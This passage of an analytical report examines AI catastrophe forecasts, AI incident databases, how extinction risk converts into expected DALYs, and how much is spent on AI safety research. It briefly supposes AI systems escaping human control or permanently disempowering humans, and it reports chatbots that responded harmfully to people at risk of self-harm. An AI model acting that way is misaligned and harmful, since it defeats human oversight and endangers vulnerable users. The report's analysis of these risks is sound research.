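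The tournament's format may also help explain why the gap did not narrow. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants complained about slow written exchanges and hasty notes. One reader pointed out that 51 percent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been unusual. The tournament is the best attempt so far to narrow the gap through argument, and it failed, but this does not prove that argument can never narrow it.

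By 2025, the outcomes of 38 shorter-range questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

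Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a participant's accuracy had almost no correlation with their view of the long-term risks. We therefore cannot conclude that the experts are also right about extinction. These findings support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that we cannot yet use short-range forecasting records to decide whom to believe. They also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that, if we must use some estimate, it should be the superforecasters'.

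Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the estimates are probably too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Both effects are plausible. However, they deliberately leave out reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI. The poor forecasts of AI progress show that errors can also go in the other direction.

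### The latest forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives newer figures, from a panel it surveyed in May and June 2026. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and asked for the chance that AI would cause one. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the median answers from AI experts:

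| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Part of the uncertainty is therefore about the speed of progress, and observers will be able to see by 2030 which scenario is closer to the truth. The harder question of what happens once very capable AI exists would remain. The table also gives only medians, so it does not show how far individual experts disagree.

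The panel considered smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance, and the median superforecaster 70 percent, that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Several such events would begin to provide the record that is missing now. But to estimate the probability of a global catastrophe from them, researchers would need a relation between size and frequency like the one for asteroid impacts, and AI disasters with different causes may not follow such a relation. Researchers may learn little from a power grid crash, for example, about whether a superintelligent AI would obey people.

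### Chance and ignorance

Analysts call a situation deeply uncertain when people do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities of different outcomes. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) explains why a single probability describes such a situation poorly.

If you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, and one has a star and two are blank, you know that at least one side has a star and at most four do. Lohn calls the lower share (1/6) Belief and the upper share (4/6) Plausibility. The gap between them is ignorance. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star, but that number wouldn't show how little you know.

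An expert's view of AI can likewise have three parts that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance. Lohn converts them into a probability as follows:

probability = C / (C + N)

An expert who claims to understand the risk well may say 25 percent and mean C = 0.25 and N = 0.75, with no ignorance. Another expert who claims to know almost nothing could also say 25 percent and mean C = 0.001 and N = 0.003, with 99.6 percent ignorance.

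Lohn applies this to a follow-up study of the tournament in which a "concerned" group put the risk at 25 percent and a "sceptical" group at 0.1 percent, a 250-fold difference. In principle, both groups could have seen equally strong evidence for a catastrophe (C = 0.0005) and disagreed only about the evidence against it. The researchers did not ask for the extra figures, so nobody knows whether the groups did.

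The method shows how much experts don't know, but it doesn't reduce their ignorance. They would still have to invent the numbers, and the results depend heavily on how analysts combine them. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe. Their combined Belief is 32 percent if the remainder is ignorance, but only 3 or 4 percent if it is certainty that no catastrophe will happen. A government also couldn't set a budget from a range as wide as 0.1 percent Belief to 99.7 percent Plausibility, the range for the second expert described earlier. Lohn adds that such a high Plausibility might lead policymakers to act more aggressively, so ignorance does not automatically favour a small budget.

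Survey forecasts may also be too low for the formula Jones uses to set budgets. The formula starts from the risk without any mitigation, but most respondents presumably expect companies and governments to take some precautions. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubted that the risk without mitigation can even be defined. With climate change, analysts can describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions, but AI companies work on making their systems reliable and controllable anyway because customers want that.

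### Whether a budget needs a reliable number

One reply to the sceptics is that governments already prepare for rare disasters on the basis of judgement. For example, they pay for armies without a reliable estimate of the chance of a major war. This shows that a government can reasonably spend money on a danger without an agreed probability, but not how much it should spend. The comparison is also imperfect because wars have happened many times. NIH's large programme against bioterrorism is a poor example of acting before any harm has occurred, because it began only after the anthrax attacks.

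*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) responds to Narayanan and Kapoor by arguing that probabilities for unique events can be useful for policy. Hickman works for the forecasting site Metaculus and co-wrote the paper on the tournament. Stating a number does make a disagreement easier to examine. Two officials who both call a risk "serious" may not notice that they disagree, but if one says 0.1 percent and the other 10 percent, each can ask the other for reasons. But the tournament suggests that people can examine each other's reasons for months and still not agree.

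Another reply is that a government must decide how much to spend on AI safety even if it cannot put a number on the risk. If it spends nothing, it acts as if the benefits were too small to justify any spending. Uncertainty about the risk is therefore no argument for keeping the present budget, which may be an accident of history, as many of NIH's budgets seem to be. But the reply does not show that the present budget is too small. A budget also does not show what officials believe about the risk, because they may expect a large risk and think research would do little to reduce it.

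The third reply is the most useful in practice. A government can decide without knowing the exact risk if every reasonable value leads to the same decision. Suppose again that the world spends $1 billion a year on AI safety and that tractability is 0.01, as Jones guessed. More spending passes a US agency's test if the risk of extinction over ten years is above about 0.03 percent. The tournament's medians, spread evenly over the years to 2100, come to about 0.05 percent per decade for superforecasters and 0.4 percent for AI experts. Both figures are above the threshold, so the two groups could agree to spend more while still disagreeing about the risk.

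The agreement is fragile. The superforecasters' lower-quartile estimate is close to zero, below the threshold. If current spending were $10 billion a year, or if tractability were ten times lower, the threshold would rise to 0.3 percent and the two medians would fall on opposite sides of it. In a third of Jones's simulations over a range of risks, the optimal spending was zero. A range of risk estimates can therefore support a modest increase more easily than a budget of hundreds of billions of dollars, but even the modest increase requires rough agreement on tractability.

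Narayanan and Kapoor propose a similar but stricter rule. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and are helpful "even if the risk is negligible". Research that makes AI systems more secure against hackers could meet this condition, because it has benefits today. Research that only helps to prevent extinction could never meet it, however large the risk, so in practice the rule bases policy on the lowest estimate. The rule may be sensible for laws that restrict what people can do, which are Narayanan and Kapoor's main concern. It is harder to defend for research grants, which restrict nobody and may be the only way to find out how large the risk is.

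## Turning AI risk into a burden figure

To compare AI with heart disease or malaria, researchers must express its harm in DALYs. One way is to count the harm AI systems have already done, using public incident databases. The other is to calculate an expected burden, which is the harm a catastrophe would do multiplied by its probability and spread over the years in which it could happen.

### What incident databases record

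The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, collects cases in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes how editors decide what to include. They start from a published source, such as a news article or a court filing, and check whether the database already covers the event, so ten articles about one crash count as one incident. They also apply a "but-for" test, leaving out an event if the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The AI system need not be the only cause or even the main one.

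Near misses also count as incidents, such as when a scammer clones a relative's voice and a bank employee stops the victim from sending money. If a robot detects its own fault and shuts down, that usually doesn't count, because the safeguard worked. The editors record public allegations without investigating whether each one is true.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 362 incidents in this database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year before 2022. The OECD runs a separate monitor that searches the news automatically in several languages. It found 435 incidents in January 2026, and its six-month average was 326 a month, almost as many as the other database records in a year. The gap is partly because people check every entry in the smaller database, while the larger one contains many duplicates. There was also still no consensus definition of an AI incident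 in July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

### Why incidents do not add up to DALYs

To calculate DALYs, researchers need to know how old the dead were and how badly the survivors were hurt. The editors of the AI Incident Database record who built the system, who used it and who was harmed, and they write a description of about 500 characters. The database has no fields for ages, numbers of deaths or the length of an illness. An entry may concern one person or thousands.

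Some researchers add severity ratings. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses data from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates about 1,500 incidents on ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, loss of privacy and damage to democracy. These ratings help rank incidents, but a rating of 4 does not necessarily mean twice the harm of a rating of 2, and neither can be converted into years of life. Several of the ten harms are not health losses, so DALYs would leave them out even if the data were perfect.

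Even if researchers read every report and filled in the missing ages and injuries, they would have only the burden of publicised harm, which may be a small and unusual part of the total. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that the databases depend on media coverage and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies and organisations. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that slow-building harm, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, rarely produces a single event that a journalist or a court would notice.

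Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, show how large the gap between recorded and estimated incidents can be. They studied how often chatbots in the United States encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations with people seeking support. For 2025, they found 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database, six of which described individual people. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had also reported how often its models responded badly in difficult conversations of this kind. The researchers applied these rates to all chatbots and estimated that there were about 4 million harmful conversations in 2025.

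That estimate is rough because it assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. It also counts conversations rather than lost years of healthy life. Suppose one in 100,000 of these conversations led to a death that would not otherwise have happened, and each death took away 50 years of life. The burden would be 2,000 DALYs. If the rate were one in 1,000, the burden would be 200,000 DALYs, about half the burden of HIV/AIDS among Americans in 2019. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth. Mengesha and colleagues stress that a full analysis needs the net harm, so researchers would also have to subtract the deaths that chatbots prevent.

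Better data exist, but mostly inside companies. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can collect comprehensive records on their own systems, while public databases are limited to what people have published or volunteered. New laws will help only a little. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the EU requires some companies to report serious incidents but doesn't require the authorities to publish the reports. California's law applies only to a few developers and to the most serious events.

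For now, the databases are more useful for identifying kinds of harm than for measuring them. Mengesha and colleagues treat the recorded incidents as a lower limit on the true harm, which is reasonable if the allegations are accurate. But even a complete count of incidents would be of little use for estimating the risk of extinction.

### The expected burden of extinction

Expected burden can be calculated without past cases, as long as someone supplies a probability. Take a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone within ten years:

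1. The world has about 8.2 billion people. If each would otherwise live another 40 years, extinction would cost 328 billion years of life.
2. Multiplying by 1 percent gives 3.28 billion expected DALYs.
3. Spread over ten years, that is 328 million DALYs a year.

*Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* reports a global disease burden of 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023, made up of 1.81 billion years of life lost and 0.99 billion years lived with disability. A 1 percent risk of extinction would therefore equal about 12 percent of the burden of all disease and injury. That would be more than the burden of ischaemic heart disease, the largest single cause (193 million DALYs), and slightly more than that of all injuries combined (316 million).

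The assumption of 40 years is probably a little low. *Public health round-up* puts global life expectancy at 73.3 years in 2023, and the average person alive is in their early thirties, which leaves about 40. But the Global Burden of Disease study uses a standard life expectancy that is longer than most people can expect. WHO's *The top 10 causes of death* puts deaths in 2023 at 61 million, so the 1.81 billion years of life lost come to about 30 per death, even though people who die in an ordinary year are much older on average than people who are alive. An extinction would kill people of every age, so the study's method would give a figure above 40, perhaps 50 or more, which would raise the burden by a quarter or more.

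For the United States, 330 million people with 40 years each would lose 13.2 billion years of life, which gives 13 million expected DALYs a year. Ischaemic heart disease cost Americans about 8.9 million in 2019. The probability changes these results far more than the number of remaining years does:

| Chance of extinction within ten years | World, expected DALYs a year | Compared with the world's disease burden | United States, expected DALYs a year |
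|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33 million | 1.2% | 1.3 million |
| 1% | 328 million | 12% | 13 million |
| 10% | 3.28 billion | 117% | 132 million |

At 0.1 percent, AI would rank well below diabetes, which accounts for 90 million DALYs a year, and at 10 percent it would exceed all diseases and injuries combined. The forecasting tournament's median estimates were about 0.05 percent per decade for superforecasters and 0.4 percent for AI experts, which would give 16 million and 131 million DALYs a year. By comparison, the estimate of the world's total disease burden has a margin of error of about 10 percent either way.

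The expected burden is proportional to the death toll as well as the probability. A 1 percent chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and a 0.1 percent chance of extinction both give an expected burden of 33 million DALYs a year. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly impossible could therefore still estimate a large burden if they think smaller catastrophes are likely enough.

An expected burden also differs from a disease burden in that nobody will ever observe it. Heart disease kills millions of people every year, so its expected and actual figures are nearly the same. For extinction, the actual figure would be zero in every year except one, when it would be 328 billion, more than a century's worth of the world's disease. The 328 million is an average over possible futures, most of which contain no catastrophe. Funders who care about average results can compare it with the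 figure for heart disease, but those who must show voters fewer deaths within a few years may reasonably treat the two differently.

### Discounting and future people

The calculation so far counts a year of life in 2060 the same as a year of life today. Economists often discount later benefits: at 3 percent a year, a benefit one year from now counts for 3 percent less. The original DALY did this too, but the Global Burden of Disease study dropped discounting in its 2010 round.

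At a discount rate of 3 percent, 40 years of life are worth about 23, and the expected burden falls from 328 million to 190 million DALYs a year. If we also discount for the years before the catastrophe, it falls to about 160 million. For a fair comparison, we have to discount the disease burden too. If we treat each death in 2023 as a loss of 30 years, the world total would fall from 2.80 billion to about 2.2 billion DALYs. AI's 190 million would equal about 9 percent of that total, compared with 12 percent before discounting, so discounting makes little difference as long as we count only people alive today.

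It makes a great difference once future people count. Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from being born. If the population stayed at 8.2 billion, each year after an extinction would add another 8.2 billion lost years of life. For a 1 percent risk over ten years, the results are as follows:

| Who counts | Discount rate | Expected DALYs a year |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | None | 328 million |
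| People alive today | 3% | 190 million |
| Everyone, now and in the future | 3% | 273 million |
| Everyone, now and in the future | 1% | 820 million |
| Everyone who lives in the next 1,000 years | None | 8.2 billion |

At a 3 percent discount rate, all future generations add less than half as much to the burden as the people alive today, because a year of life two centuries from now has almost no weight. Without discounting, future generations outweigh everything else, and the total depends on how long humanity would otherwise survive. Two people who agree on the probability and the facts could therefore calculate burdens that differ by a factor of more than 40.

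Either choice is defensible, but counting only people alive today makes the figure more comparable with disease burdens. When a child dies of malaria, a disease-burden study counts the years of life the child lost, but not the lives of descendants who will never be born. Counting descendants only for AI would make AI look worse partly because of the difference in method. Someone who thinks extinction is uniquely bad because it ends humanity's future can still argue for more funding on those grounds, but would have to use a measure other than the DALY.

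### Losing control without dying

The probabilities from the survey by Grace and colleagues cover both extinction and a future in which humans survive but permanently lose control to AI systems. Multiplying them by 40 lost years per person would therefore count the survivors as dead.

We can instead give disempowerment a disability weight, as burden studies do for illness. Suppose the 1 percent risk is half extinction and half disempowerment, and disempowerment has a weight of 0.2. Extinction then contributes 164 million DALYs a year and disempowerment 33 million, for a total of 197 million.

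The 0.2 has no real basis. Disability weights measure loss of health, and people ruled by an AI might be perfectly healthy. Some people would set the weight at zero if the AI provided for everyone, while others would consider a permanent loss of freedom almost as bad as death. The total would range from 164 million to 328 million, so in this example the choice of weight matters much less than the probability. However, a weight cannot go above 1, so DALYs cannot represent a future worse than death.

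The study counts all of a person's lost years of life in the year of death, but it counts disability year by year as people live with it. A permanent loss of control would therefore add only 1.6 billion DALYs in its first year (8.2 billion people at a weight of 0.2), although most of the harm would come later. The 33 million above instead includes all 40 years at once, so that disempowerment and extinction are counted the same way.

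### One death, several causes

People who agree on the number of deaths might still disagree about which ones to blame on AI. Burden studies assign each death to one cause. In an example from Wang, a hundred people who die with both HIV and tuberculosis all count as HIV deaths. This keeps the total equal to the number of people who died, but it doesn't show that better antibiotics might have saved some of them.

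An AI-assisted pandemic would raise the same problem. Suppose half of the 1 percent extinction risk comes from people who use AI to design a virus, and the other half from AI systems that escape human control. The people killed by the virus would die of an infection, so the usual rule would assign them to infectious disease. The but-for test that the AI Incident Database uses would assign them to AI, provided the attackers could not have made the virus without it. The table gives expected DALYs a year under each rule:

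| Rule | AI | Infectious disease | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each death goes to its immediate cause | 164 million | 164 million | 328 million |
| Each death goes to AI if AI was necessary | 328 million | 0 | 328 million |
| Both fields count the virus deaths | 328 million | 164 million | 492 million |

The choice of rule can halve AI's estimated burden even if the danger stays the same. If AI researchers and pandemic researchers each claim the virus deaths in their funding requests, their combined figure exceeds the true total by half. Anyone who adds separate estimates for AI and engineered pandemics has to check which one includes the pandemics that AI makes possible.

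Health researchers have a method that fits AI better. Besides sorting deaths by disease, they estimate how much of the burden comes from risk factors such as smoking and air pollution. They calculate how much smaller the burden would be if people's exposure to a risk factor were as low as it could be, and attribute the difference to that factor. They can attribute the same death to several risk factors, because a smoker with high blood pressure might have avoided a fatal heart attack either by quitting or by lowering their blood pressure. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* attributes almost half of the world's disease burden to risk factors that people could change.

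AI could be treated as a risk factor for pandemics in the same way. If safeguards on AI models would prevent 40 percent of the expected deaths from engineered viruses, and strict checks on companies that sell DNA would prevent 80 percent, both figures could be correct even though they add up to 120 percent. Each would be useful to a funder considering that measure, as long as nobody added them together. But both percentages would be judgements, because researchers can compare smokers with non-smokers but can't observe a comparable world without advanced AI.

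### When prevention keeps the burden low

A low burden can mean that a danger is small or that people are containing it. The AI Incident Database's website cites aviation as a model. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly because the industry investigates its accidents and learns from them. If airlines now had 100 deaths in a year, the same amount of travel at the 1970 death rate would have caused 8,100. A funder who looked only at the 100 might decide aviation safety was a poor use of money and cut the work that keeps the number low.

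The chatbot estimates show a similar effect on a smaller scale. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that conversations in which people sought support about suicide or self-harm rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while harmful responses rose only from 2.4 million to 4 million. If the chatbots had responded as badly in 2025 as in 2024, there would have been about 7.2 million harmful responses. By this rough estimate, better models prevented about 3 million of them, even though the total rose.

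Both examples work because someone measured the harm before safety improved, but no such measurement exists for an AI catastrophe. A present burden of zero is therefore weak evidence against funding and no evidence that past funding worked.

### Paying for pandemics in advance

Pandemic preparedness is the closest example in health of spending on harm that has not yet happened. COVID-19 had no burden in 2019. *Unequal disease burdens* reports that in 2021 it was the second-largest cause of lost health in the world, behind disorders of newborns. By 2023, it had dropped out of the ten leading causes of death. A government that matched its research spending to the previous year's burden would have spent nothing on such a disease before the pandemic and too much after the worst was over.

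Expected burden avoids this problem. The share of the world's burden from respiratory infections and tuberculosis doubled between 2019 and 2021, or roughly 350 million extra DALYs over the two years. The world has had two respiratory pandemics on at least that scale in about a century, the influenza of 1918 and COVID-19. If one occurs every 50 years, the expected burden is 7 million DALYs a year, including years without a pandemic. That can justify paying for vaccine research and disease monitoring in those years too.

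Two pandemics are too few to establish the true rate. It could be one in 20 years or one in 200, which would put the expected burden anywhere from about 18 million to 2 million DALYs a year. Proposed probabilities of AI extinction differ by far more than this factor of ten. Pandemics are also better understood than AI risk, since scientists know how viruses spread and have seen vaccines work. The example therefore supports spending before harm occurs better than it supports any particular sum for AI.

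Engineered pandemics are a closer match to AI risk because they have no comparable record. Shulman and Thornley use Ord's estimate of a 3 percent risk over the next hundred years. If such a pandemic killed 5 billion people and each lost 40 years of life, that risk would equal 60 million expected DALYs a year, more than eight times the figure for a repeat of COVID-19. Health officials who use this risk to justify a larger budget rely on the same kind of unmeasured probability as people who want more money for AI safety.

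## Counting what is spent on AI safety research

Showing that AI safety is underfunded requires an estimate of how much money the field gets as well as a burden figure. NIH can add up its own grants, but money for AI safety comes from foundations, governments and companies, which keep separate accounts and disagree about what counts as safety. Nobody publishes a complete total. Figures are fairly good for foundations but patchy for governments, and estimates for companies can differ by a factor of ten or more, depending on the definition of safety.

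### Foundations and private donors

The main philanthropic funders gave roughly $550 million to AI safety in 2025. As of August 2026, they looked likely to give about $1.8 billion that year:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
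| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Six smaller funders | about $30 million | about $50 million |

Several of these figures are estimates. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, reported a running total that rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. Doubling that increase gives about $350 million for a full year. The figure for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is little more than a guess. The foundation had announced $130 million in grants and planned to give away $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes. Coefficient Giving's $400 million for 2025 covers only the grants it lists publicly.

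The total also includes much that is not research. The OpenAI Foundation's programme on "AI resilience" covers the safety of models, but also biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals supported by Macroscopic Ventures, offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. Some of that work will be research and some will be policy advice. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement plans to spend another $10 million on journalism. A broad count of the movement's money would include the journalism, but a count of research should exclude it, along with the campaign money described in *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026).

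*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put total spending on AI safety at $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at two institutes, and at $6.56 million in 2016. It forecast $10.5 million for 2017. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a later survey of funders, puts 2017 spending at about $9 million. The 2025 total is more than 50 times either 2017 figure.

Part of that growth comes from a change in what people count. The 2017 estimate covered only organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, and it left out near-term AI policy. It was also meant to record money in the year researchers spent it, whereas the 2025 figures mostly record grants in the year funders made them.

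Annual totals can change a great deal depending on the year to which a grant is assigned. In March 2017 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years for general support. Counting grants would put all of it in 2017, when it would be nearly three times the forecast for the whole field, while counting spending would put about $10 million in each year. A count of safety research would include only the part that OpenAI used for safety, which an outsider would have to guess. Unspent donations are even harder to assign to a year. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, received cryptocurrency worth $665 million, more than all the main funders gave in 2025. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* leaves this donation out of its chart of annual funding.

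The figure for 2026 is a forecast, and later years depend heavily on the share prices of AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. That sum is for all causes, not just AI safety. The grantmaker Austin Chen suspects that the field's older donors also have much of their wealth tied up in AI. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), one commenter relays an estimated 10 percent chance that the leading AI companies lose around 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years.

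People who think the movement has too much money often add up many years of spending. Fortune (2025) cites the technology scholar Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who calculated that a few donors had together put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. That total is compatible with the annual figures above, but it covers many years, so it is not directly comparable with the $9 million for 2017 alone.

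### Governments

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a task force on the most capable AI models. The task force later became the AI Security Institute. By mid-2026, the largest identifiable government commitments were about $159 million for that institute, $74 million from the British research agency ARIA, $36.5 million in Canada, $20 million from the US National Science Foundation and $19.7 million in Australia. They add up to about $310 million. If they last three years on average, governments spend around $100 million a year.

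This rough figure could easily be too low, because a ministry can pay an institute's running costs without announcing a separate sum. But part of the money also pays for testing new models and advising ministers. The British task force's original duties, for example, included communication about AI risk, international coordination and regulation.

Spending on international programmes is also hard to count. The British institute leads the Alignment Project, a coalition that funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes Canada's contribution of $1 million. Four Canadian projects each get $165,000 for one year, or $660,000 in total, with a possible second year. They also get specialised computing resources, but Brooks doesn't give their price. If Britain reports the whole coalition's budget and Canada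 reports its own contribution, anyone who adds the two will count the Canadian money twice.

### What companies disclose

Company spending is probably the largest source of uncertainty in the total. The research group Epoch AI has broken down the costs of three AI companies for all or part of 2025. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion that year: $4.1 billion on computing power for research and development, $2.7 billion on computing power to run its models for users, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Epoch AI took the Anthropic figures from press reports and calls them somewhat speculative. The figures for the other two companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, are firmer because each had to publish detailed accounts when it sold shares in January 2026. Computing power for research made up 45 percent of MiniMax's costs and 59 percent of Z.ai's.

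None of these cost categories separates safety research from other research. The accounts record the cost of training a model the same way whether the researcher wanted to make the model more capable or to find out if it would deceive its users.

Without a figure for safety spending from the companies, analysts have estimated it from staff numbers. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated the size of the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the smaller company Conjecture. It multiplied the number of people by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover benefits, offices, computing power and other costs. This gave a total of about $32 million a year for the four companies, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The team sizes were guesses, with ranges as wide as 10 to 40 people at Anthropic, and date from when Anthropic had 164 employees.

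The doubling is also out of date. It was based on two nonprofits, whose total costs were 1.6 and 3.3 times their salaries. At Anthropic in 2025, computing power for research alone cost 1.4 times as much as staff and all other non-computing expenses combined. If safety researchers use close to an average share of it, doubling their salaries leaves out much of what their work costs.

A newer headcount also leaves out computing power. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson roughly estimated that the people at AI companies who focus on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight (Olson, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*). If that means 300 people, they would cost $180 million a year at $600,000 each, the cost per employee that *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* used for OpenAI and Anthropic. If each also used $2 million of computing power, the total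 would be $780 million. A headcount also misses engineers who spend a day a week on safety, and it depends on job titles that companies choose.

Even a known safety budget can look large or small depending on what it is divided by. Anthropic reported $8.945 billion in computing and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Drawing on the documents for the company's share sale, Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If Anthropic spent $500 million a year on safety, that would be 2.8 percent of its annual computing costs at the early 2026 rate, but only 0.06 percent of the commitments. Mowshowitz also explains that the company's apparent $80 billion loss was an accounting effect of its rising share price. Counting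 that loss as spending would make the safety share far too small.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic used the documents to play down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wanted to sound like a normal company to investors. Anthropic also has reason to emphasise safety when it addresses regulators or recruits researchers, so its general statements can't substitute for a spending figure.

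### Counting publications instead

Publications are easier to count than money. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026), Finke collected the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 posts from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index. Finke used a language model to classify each publication, from its title alone, as safety, capabilities or something else. A publication counted as safety if the model rated that more likely than not. Finke then estimated how the safety share of each company's publications had changed over time.

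Anthropic's safety share had fallen, OpenAI's had risen and DeepMind's had risen slightly. The fall at Anthropic surprised Finke, since the company has a reputation as the most safety-minded of the three. But the margins of error for the companies overlapped or nearly did, and Finke warned that a blog post on a company's front page differs from a paper in an index.

Commenters on Finke's post pointed out more serious problems. Anthropic publishes much of its safety work on a separate alignment blog, which the count missed. DeepMind publishes a lot of research in other sciences, which lowers its safety share even if it divides its language model work the way its competitors do. And AI companies rarely publish research that would help competitors build better models.

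The last problem could greatly distort the result. A company with 100 safety projects and 900 capability projects might publish 80 percent of the safety work and 10 percent of the capability work. The public would then see 80 safety papers and 90 capability papers, so safety would be 47 percent of the company's publications but only 10 percent of its projects. A change in what the company publishes could also look like a change in its priorities.

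Studies of academic papers avoid some of this because they cover universities too. *Whose Safety?* found that 6.4 percent of accepted papers in 2025 were about safety, a higher share than the 1 to 3 percent that Bengio and colleagues estimated in 2023. But the share of papers can differ from the share of money spent, because a theoretical paper may cost little more than its author's salary, while an experiment that trains a large model can cost millions.

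Search terms can also change meaning. The number of preprints on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method based on people's ratings, rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Safety researchers helped develop the method, but it is now a standard way to make chatbots useful. A study that still counts the term as a safety topic will record a boom in safety research that is largely ordinary product development.

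### Money that is hard to assign

Training on human feedback is the clearest case of work that serves two purposes, since it makes a model both less likely to help with a crime and better at following a customer's instructions. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* lists it among companies' contributions to safety, while Trout stresses that it improves their products, and both can be right. The overlap matters for policy as well as accounting, because Gan finds that committing a company in advance to a fixed share of safety research has little downside unless that research also advances capability.

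NIH has the same difficulty with projects that fit several diseases, and it counts the full cost of each project under every disease it fits. An AI company could likewise list the full cost of human feedback under both safety and capability. That works if each total is used on its own, but people who call AI safety underfunded usually compare the two, and a ratio of safety to capability spending makes little sense if the same money is in both.

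General research raises a different problem, because its value for safety may only become clear later. A mathematician's work on proving that software is correct could help to control a superintelligence, even if the mathematician has never thought about one. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* excludes such work unless the people doing it see themselves as part of the safety field. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates academic spending at $220,000 a year if only academics within the AI safety community count, and at $64 million, about 290 times as much, if related work by others counts as well.

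Some programmes are designed to fund more than safety research. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, for example, offers grants, office space and computing power for projects in both science and safety. A researcher would have to look at each project to work out how much of the money goes to safety, because the programme's total covers both.

Money that passes through several organisations can be counted more than once, but this is easier to deal with. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy and granted $6.67 million in total. Adding both funders' grants would count up to $3.1 million twice, so *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* removes Open Philanthropy's payments to the fund. The National Science Foundation's $20 million safety programme included $5 million from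 Open Philanthropy, which could appear in both a government and a philanthropic total. Stan reports that the research nonprofit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and adding that grant to Redwood's own spending would also count the money twice.

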